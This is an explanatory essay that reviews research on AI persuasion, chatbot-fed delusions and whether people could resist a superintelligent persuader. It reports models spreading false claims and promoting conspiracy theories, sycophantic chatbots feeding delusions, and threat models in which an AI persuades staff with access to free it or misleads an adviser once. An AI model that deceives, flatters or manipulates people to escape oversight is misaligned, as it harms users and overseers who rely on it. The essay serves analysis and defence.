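Picking one of nine animals conveys only slightly more information than answering three yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish eight possibilities. A belief such as "my bank will fail on Friday, so I should take my money out today" contains far more information and connects to what the person already knows about banks and money. None of these experiments gave anyone a belief like this.

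Finer control of brain activity might not be enough to give someone a particular belief. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that the region they studied has about 10 million neurons, and they controlled activity at only about ten sites. Nobody knows what pattern of activity would amount to a belief about a bank, and the pattern probably differs from person to person.

An image might do harm without conveying a complex belief. Both Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. A shift too small to notice in any one voter could matter if millions saw the picture. Neither team tested this. Changes that affect whether an omelette looks like a cat may not affect judgements of character, which also depend on what voters have heard about the candidate.

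A machine could currently give people a complicated false belief much more effectively with words than without them, because language can express the whole belief. But putting the belief into words also gives people a chance to understand it, question it and ask somebody else about it.

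## How well do people resist persuasion and delusion in talks with AI today?

People have defences against false claims made in words. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental habits for judging whether to believe what others tell them. Speakers can often gain by deceiving their listeners, so listening would soon stop benefiting people who believed everything they heard. The researchers compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People walk confidently because they monitor those around them, mostly without noticing, and they watch more closely when somebody behaves oddly.

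Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people believe first and doubt later. Participants read statements about supposed words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. Participants distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

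Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that people are not strongly gullible. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Mercier, a cognitive scientist, explained that people first compare a claim with what they already know. If it doesn't fit, they reject it unless they hear a good argument or trust the source. For example, people who guess the length of the Nile and then see somebody else's guess move about a third of the way towards it. Someone who guessed 3,000 miles and saw 6,000 would typically settle on about 4,000.

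Mercier also points to famous methods of persuasion that failed. There is no evidence that flashing "Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen too briefly for people to notice makes them drink more of it. During the Korean War, captors starved prisoners, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours, but won hardly any real converts. Tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds.

These failures are weak evidence about chatbots, which can give reasons at a length that advertisements don't allow. Mercier himself thinks good arguments can produce the most dramatic changes of mind. He told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't worried about AI persuasion, partly because the internet already has more articles than anyone will read, but he added that language models were not his field. Since then, researchers have tested how well models can persuade people in conversation.

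### Nine minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved ratings nearly 12 points toward its side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

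Conversation with an AI model was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Most of GPT-4o's effect faded within a month, but 36–42% remained, so the change was more than politeness towards the chatbot.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched that of a much larger model.

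Telling the model to give people plenty of facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. Information about the person added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

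Many of the models' claims were wrong. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points and produce about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. But the false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the team told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

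### Knowing the listener

Another experiment found a larger role for personal information. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes online debates in which 900 people faced either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents could see facts about the participant's background. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of comparisons that weren't ties, where equal persuasiveness would have given 50%.

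*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that when GPT-4 had no personal information about its opponents, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Francesco Salvi, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team found no sign in GPT-4's style that it was tailoring its arguments. GPT-4 was more logical and formal than the human debaters, who told more personal stories.

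The two studies are hard to reconcile exactly because they used different models, topics and kinds of conversation. In the debates, personal information and GPT-4 together raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 81%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg's much larger sample is better evidence about personal information in general, and it suggests that such information makes today's models only slightly more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that comparisons between AI and human persuaders vary widely, largely because of context.

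### When the persuader is wrong

When people are persuaded to change a political opinion, their new view may be an improvement, and there is no answer key to check it against. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions instead. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions while a human or AI partner argued for the right answer to some and the wrong answer to others. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human partners for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

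People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, to 78.0% and 62.4% respectively.

They also learned as the questions went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, with the decline coming when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had once stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This is how epistemic vigilance should work, but it depended on people knowing enough to notice when Claude was wrong.

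People who lack that knowledge do worse. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. This suggested that evidence could persuade people who believe in conspiracy theories, despite their reputation for ignoring it. The study left open whether a model could increase such beliefs just as easily.

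In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could both raise and lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-checking system rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary version had similar effects. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it.

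Truth did have some advantages. About 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief down to about 6 points below where it had started. But those corrections came immediately, and people who use a misleading chatbot at home may never get one.

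Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes refused to argue for the conspiracy. The remaining increase shows that true statements can mislead too. For example, a model could truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments and that aircraft leave long white trails, and let the listener connect the two.

Newer models differed greatly when the researchers told them to promote a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. The participants were similar across models, so much of their protection came from the model's developer.

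Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. After a model argued against the conspiracy, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for it, the share rose by at most about 9 points, and the increases could have been due to chance. Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective ones, which people can sincerely hold without acting on them. Someone who sees their boss shredding documents will probably be afraid to speak, while people who say the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks rarely act as if the CIA might kill them for saying so. A nine-point rise on a questionnaire may be a change in reflective belief. But the posts were hypothetical, and people can act on a belief without telling anyone.

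### More arguments or stranger ones?

The best evidence comparing AI with skilled human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and research them in advance, and offered the best persuaders up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, about 6 points less than the AI systems did. None of this shows whether AI persuades with a new kind of argument or with more of the usual kind.

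The researchers then invited the debaters back and gave them a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. After eight hours with the tool, 43 of them tried again. They made more factual claims, but their results did not improve significantly.

Shin and colleagues found that Go players improved after studying AI moves. Typing seems to have held the debaters back. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

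The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The same pattern held among the humans alone. This is strong evidence that today's AI persuades people by making many claims rather than by using methods unfamiliar to humans. It seems to use the same method as a good debater, only faster and at greater length.

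The evidence is not quite conclusive, because a 50-word limit would also rule out any new kind of argument that needed more space. The claims may also matter for different reasons. Each one might add a little, a large number might impress people, or a long list might be more likely to include the one point that convinces a particular listener. If it's the last of these, the AI would be fitting its argument to the person without knowing anything about them.

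Researchers also disagree about the role of confidence. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage partly to its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". In the debating experiments, the AI systems used fewer such words than people did and still won.

People barely noticed when claims were false, which is the most troubling result for the idea of vigilance. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Checking a claim against what you know doesn't help much when the claim is about a statistic you have never heard of, and people don't have time to look up 37 claims in 14 minutes.

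Maynard (2026) suggests another reason in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*. The qualities that make chatbots useful may also make people less wary of them. People often judge a speaker by signs of ignorance or an ulterior motive, and a fluent, patient chatbot may show neither. This is a hypothesis, and people can still become suspicious, as the quiz takers who stopped trusting Claude did. A general warning gave people some protection in the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), where some participants read it before a model tried to change their views.

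AI can also change what people do. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

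But the effects of a single conversation fade. When the researchers asked 2,782 people about their political opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The extra willingness to donate had also disappeared after about four and a half months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgement persisted for about two weeks, but that is a short time, and the study had only 53 participants.

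### Conversations that feed delusions

In these experiments, researchers told the model what to argue, and the conversations ended within minutes. In the most harmful cases outside the laboratory, the user usually introduces the idea, the chatbot agrees with it, and they talk for weeks.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) opens with the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a group that collects such cases, has documented almost 300. Journalists have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These cases come from a campaign group and news reports, so they show that the harm occurs but not how common it is.

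*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from such cases. The chatbots encouraged users to think of themselves as exceptional, users and chatbots exchanged affectionate messages, and users misunderstood whether the AI was conscious. Conversations with romantic or friendly themes were especially long. One participant died by suicide, and others spent weeks deluded, which badly damaged their careers and relationships.

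*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue conversations from 18 people who said they had been through a delusional spiral. The chatbots still showed behaviour typical of such spirals.

Two companies have published figures on how often this might happen. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them might have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT, since any group that large includes people with psychosis.

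In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic reports that the conversations came from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 conversations, or roughly 1,150 in total, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential to distort value judgements was the next most common problem.

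The Decoder calculated that, at the same rate, ChatGPT would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. That assumes ChatGPT behaves like Claude and attracts similar users. The measure also covers potential rather than actual harm, because the tool had access to what Claude wrote but not to what users later believed. The frequency of moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Anthropic does not know why. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss their problems with it.

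### Illness, flattery or both

It is disputed how far chatbots cause delusions and how far they attract people already at risk or worsen their condition. In 2025 psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. A single case like this can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

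*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* argues that even a healthy person who reasons well can spiral into delusion when talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In the paper's simulations, an ideal reasoner, who adjusts each belief exactly as probability theory requires, can still become confident of something false after talking to such a chatbot. Making the chatbot stick to facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

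For example, suppose you think an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and there are ten relevant facts. Five are twice as likely if the idea is right, and five are twice as likely if it is wrong. Together they would leave you at 50%. But if a chatbot mentions only the five in favour, the odds double five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, and you end up 97% sure. Every fact is true, and your only mistake is to treat the chatbot's selection as a fair sample.

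The simulation shows that flattery could be enough to cause delusion, but it doesn't show that this has happened in any real case. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that sometimes flatter them, and few become deluded, so other things must matter too. Isolation, lack of sleep and a history of mental illness are obvious candidates. Settling the question would require comparing people who were equally at risk but used chatbots for very different amounts of time.

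It is also unclear how many of these people believed they had received a profound new idea, but some did. The New York Times reported the case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, who spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT. He became convinced that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he tried to warn the authorities. He stopped believing this after he described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly not real.

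A mathematician could have seen that there was nothing in Brooks's idea, but Brooks couldn't tell it from a real discovery that he only partly understood. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether it was real, but ChatGPT had helped invent it. Alpöge couldn't fully explain his AI system's result either, but he could test it with a proof checker.

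## Could people hold out against a far more capable persuader?

Today's chatbots persuade people mostly by making more claims than a person could type in the same time. A far more capable system might find methods nobody has thought of, and people would have to resist them without knowing what to look for.

The pessimistic argument has three premises: human minds have undiscovered weaknesses, a system much smarter than people would find many of them, and people would not recognise an attempt to exploit a weakness they didn't know they had. If all three are true, the system could change people's minds whether or not it told them the truth. How far it could change them depends on how serious the weaknesses are, which the premises do not specify.

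### Weaknesses nobody has found

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare these weaknesses to optical illusions. Designers can now make illusions that nobody could have made fifty years ago, because scientists have learned more about how the brain processes colour and motion, though they know much less about how it stores memories or works out what a sentence means. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure ("Maybe, maybe not") whether a superintelligence could create "memory illusions", which would make people remember an instruction their boss never gave, or "reasoning illusions", which would reliably make them reason badly.

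People already make some reasoning mistakes predictably. When told that a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and that the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10p. It costs 5p, as anyone can confirm by adding 5p and £1.05. A mistake like this would be much more dangerous if it also affected how people checked their answer. People can use a ruler to confirm that two lines are equal when they look unequal, but often they can check an argument only with more reasoning.

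Companies and criminals have found many weaknesses in how people think by trial and error. In an article on the website of VUB, his university in Brussels, Vincent Ginis calls online fraud and manipulative web design "brute-force attacks on the human mind". Their creators test tricks on huge numbers of people without a deep understanding of how people think. It would be surprising if they had found every weakness. But these tricks get only some people to click a link or send money, and only some of the time. They are evidence of many small weaknesses, but nobody has found one that would let a machine make anyone believe anything.

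A machine could look for weaknesses by practising on an imitation of a person. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021) describes researchers who recorded people playing three simple games and trained a neural network to play as they did. The researchers then trained a second network to manipulate the first before trying it on people. Training it on people from the start would have taken much longer. In one game, players chose between two squares 100 times, and the second network tried to steer them towards one square by secretly deciding which would give a reward on each turn.

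Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has pointed out that it is easier to train a system to manipulate people than to train one to protect them. Developers can measure whether somebody accepted a belief or made a choice. Nobody has an equally clear test for telling manipulation from useful information, so it is harder to say what a protective system should learn.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the history of protein folding. In a scenario published in 2008, Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence could predict how a few carefully chosen proteins fold, and critics called this fantasy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which are far from superintelligent, can now do it for almost all biological proteins. So machines can easily do some things that people find hard. But people, unlike proteins, can change their behaviour in response to being studied, and those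 who have fallen for a trick can warn others.

A warning doesn't always protect people, even from a persuader of ordinary human intelligence. The Spectator recounts a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text, to let it out. The gatekeepers knew the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them, but at least two let it out. Their choice endangered nobody, though, because the box was imaginary.

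### Strategies people would not recognise

The third premise draws on Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), which calls a system cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A chess novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the pieces over, so the program is uncontainable only within the game.

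Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, reports a stronger version, in which the system uses facts that people don't know in strategies that they wouldn't recognise in advance as likely to succeed. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the 10th century trying to cool a house, who might suggest running a stream through the living room. If you showed them the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or what electricity can do.

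People in the 10th century had the same kind of brain as modern engineers have, so they could have learned why an air conditioner works. The same page leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The difference may not matter much for resisting persuasion, because someone who could understand a trick after a week of lessons can still fall for it before having them.

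Yampolskiy also offers a proof that people cannot predict everything a superintelligence will do. If a person could predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof rules out perfect prediction, but people could still predict a lot. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win.

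People can also notice a strategy's effects without having predicted the strategy. A visitor from the 10th century would feel that an air-conditioned room was cold. Likewise, someone who could not say what was wrong with an argument might still notice that it had led them to hand over a password. People can therefore watch for harmful effects, although this helps less if the persuader makes many small requests that each seem harmless.

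How much a smarter system can surprise people also depends on the subject. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless it acts outside the game, for example by getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent. Chemistry is understood well enough for people to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold. People understand human psychology much less well, so they can rule out far less.

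### Is there a limit to persuasion?

Persuasion may be more like noughts and crosses than chess, in that good persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. In the largest experiment on political persuasion, larger models were only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones. If that trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much computing power would shift people's views about 10 points further on a 100-point scale. However, a new training method might not follow the trend, and results from short conversations are weak evidence of what a system could do over a year.

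Beliefs also depend on more than arguments. A man who accepts every argument against his church may stay because his family and friends belong to it, and a manager may reject evidence that her department is unnecessary because she would lose her job. An argument that ignored such interests and ties would often fail, but a capable persuader could address them. It could offer the manager a better job, befriend the man over several months, or talk to his friends.

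Another objection is that a system can be brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at influencing people. A proof checker can check a model's proof within minutes, while an attempt to change someone's politics may take months to assess. Academics are often very clever, but they rarely run the country. A commenter at The Argument replied that people differ little in intelligence, so we can infer little from those differences about a much larger gap. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a much larger gap would bring the same advantage in persuasion as in mathematics.

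Ginis replies that nobody specifically trained current models to manipulate people, yet they can already persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. He thinks we should assume that the growing abilities of the newest models extend to influencing people. This assumption is sensible when deciding how careful to be, but it doesn't measure how persuasive those models are.

These objections may show that a machine could not persuade everyone. That would be more reassuring for an election than for a laboratory, a power grid or the computers that run the system itself, where persuading one person with access could be enough. Suppose 200 employees have access, and the system has a 1% chance of persuading each of them. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

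Failed attempts would help the defenders, though, because some would be reported. If half of those who refuse report the attempt, and the system approaches one person at a time, the chance that it succeeds before the first report is about 2%. The system could improve its chances by approaching everyone at once, or by asking in a way that nobody recognised as an attempt. Requiring two people to approve each action would also help. If the employees work in 100 fixed pairs, each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in, and the chance that at least one pair does is about 1%.

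Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on persuasion in their main argument. They set reasoning illusions aside and argue that a superintelligence could defeat humanity with technology, although according to a review in Lawfare, their book leaves open whether it would succeed. Even people who are hard to persuade could therefore be in danger.

### What people could do about it

People can come to harm by acting on a simplified version of an idea, by following advice they cannot judge, or from a signal, such as a flashing image, that affects them before they have judged anything. No single protection works against all three.

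The most restrictive option is a narrow channel, which lets the system send out only answers that people or trusted programs can check. For example, the system might submit proofs in Lean, with people seeing only whether the checker accepted them. No flashing image or stirring speech can get through, and nobody has to trust the system, assuming it has no other way to affect the world. *Strong uncontainability* suggests that confidence in that assumption could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 80%, even under the best conditions.

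Even when an answer is correct, a narrow channel does little to stop people from misreading a theorem or building a weapon from a design that passed every test. Such a channel also excludes most of what people want from AI, such as advice on whether to build a dam. A company that allowed longer answers would have a more useful product. Hundreds of millions of people already talk freely with chatbots.

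People could instead ask independent AI systems for a second opinion. Allan Brooks gave up his delusion about encryption after describing it to another company's chatbot. A second system could screen images before anyone saw them, or point out that a drug helps only patients with a particular combination of traits. This works only if the second system is honest, capable enough to spot the problem, and free of the weaknesses the persuader exploits. Systems trained on similar data may share weaknesses, just as a photograph altered to fool one image program often fools others.

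*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems could remain open to manipulation. They might then exploit one another constantly, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to leave one another alone. A person who can't follow either the persuader or the adviser still has to trust one of them, though disagreement between the two gives the person a reason to wait.

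Deciding in a group and waiting before deciding help when a persuader depends on speed or on getting someone alone. The political effects of a single conversation with AI mostly disappear within months, so a committee that waited would often judge more clearly. But a majority vote helps only if most members would have resisted on their own. If each of eleven members independently has a 30% chance of being fooled, the chance that a majority is fooled is about 8%. If each has a 70% chance, it rises to about 92%.

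The persuader could also keep talking to the members while they waited, and some decisions have to be made quickly. Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture by its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. If human involvement only slows the business down, its managers will have a strong incentive to stop interfering.

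People can also refuse to hear certain arguments. A bank clerk who never transfers money at a caller's request, however convincing the caller, doesn't have to win an argument with a fraudster. Such a rule protects people from arguments they cannot answer, as long as they know in advance which requests are dangerous. It cannot protect them from a weapon somebody else builds, or from a harmful image they didn't expect.

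Refusing to listen also means missing good arguments. Dai considers the extreme case of cutting off all outside contact, even with other people, since they might be repeating what an AI told them. He thinks this would badly damage a person's moral development. It would also favour dogmatic people, because those who are sure of their values can have an AI system block every message that might change them, while those who think they may be wrong have to keep listening.

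Improving human abilities would avoid some of these trade-offs. Better teaching and general warnings about AI persuasion could help now. Mills (2026) notes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk backs technology to add machine computing power to the human brain. These approaches all assume that people can keep up with machines that may think thousands of times faster than they do. A persuader might also be able to use a brain implant to send signals that bypass a person's judgement.

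### Values outside their usual range

These protections assume that people know what they want. Dai's deeper worry is that human values themselves may break down in unfamiliar conditions. An image recognition program trained on ordinary photographs can give absurd answers about an altered one. People's sense of right and wrong also developed in a limited range of situations, and Dai suspects that their moral judgments may be close to random outside that range.

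Most people firmly believe it is wrong to kill a stranger, but they have had no practice with questions such as whether it would be good to make a million copies of a happy person, or wrong to delete one copy afterwards. A fluent argument for either side might convince them because nothing in their experience contradicts it.

A persuader could do harm without meaning to. Dai suggests that an AI system sincerely trying to learn what people most want might, in effect, search for whatever produces the strongest reaction. It could find the moral equivalent of an addictive video game, or a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. It could also give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up.

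One reply is that people can stop and reason when their instincts seem unreliable. Careful reasoning has worked well in physics, even on questions far from anything human ancestors faced. Dai accepts that instinct and reasoning can check each other, and that the confusion people feel when the two disagree is a useful warning. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he cites Nazism and cults as cases where human persuaders may have exploited this. Physicists can also use experiments to correct their mistakes, while nobody has a comparable experiment for values.

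It is also unclear what it would mean for someone's values to be mistaken. If a person is persuaded that deleting the copy is fine, perhaps that is what they now value. Dai doesn't think a random reaction to a strange situation should count as someone's real values. A practical test is whether the person still agrees after sleeping on it, hearing the other side and talking to friends. This test works against a persuader who leaves, but one who stays could influence the later judgement too.

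### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. Mills reported on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. On this view, if AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers.

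Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his reply in full. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument applies to government by AI. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

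Amodei distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called his view of tasks "mixed", because automation can save lives but may need limits. He does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive advanced models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he did not address his remarks in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills reports that Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

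Amodei's rivals defended human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Ball argued that many people in the industry silently expect human primacy to end, and that this should outrage us. Amodei accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans.

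Both sides publicly oppose government by AI while selling systems that do more and more work on their own. The blogger Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks none of the companies has a good plan for staying in control. The only better alternative to a handover he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that well-behaved AI systems can stay ahead of dangerous ones and keep them in check, but Zvi says Barak thinks this will fail on the current path.

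Amodei's distinction becomes harder to apply when the task is giving advice. If a health minister approves everything an AI system recommends, and neither she nor the voters can judge the recommendations, the system is making the decisions, even though she is still the minister and voters can still remove her. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people will not understand finance, politics or science. People could lose that understanding without ever voting to hand decisions to AI.

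Suppose the system tells this minister to add a new compound to the water supply to stop an epidemic that no doctor can yet detect. Following the advice saves 1,000 lives if the system is right and kills 100,000 people if it is wrong. Counting only lives, she should follow the advice only if she is more than 99% sure it is right.

A thousand correct recommendations in a row give her good reason to trust the next one only if it is like the others. If it is, she can be fairly confident, because a system that was wrong more than 0.3% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of such a record. But a system that meant to mislead her once, on something important, would have the same perfect record until then.

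If she refuses whenever her experts can't follow the reasons, she will sometimes reject advice that would have saved lives, and this will happen more often as the system improves. If she always obeys, she has no protection against the one recommendation that is wrong. Trying the compound in a single town would limit the harm, and the experts could study the results even without understanding the theory. But if the epidemic is due in a week and the compound takes a year to kill, the results would come too late, and she would have to decide whether to trust the system without being able to judge its reasons.
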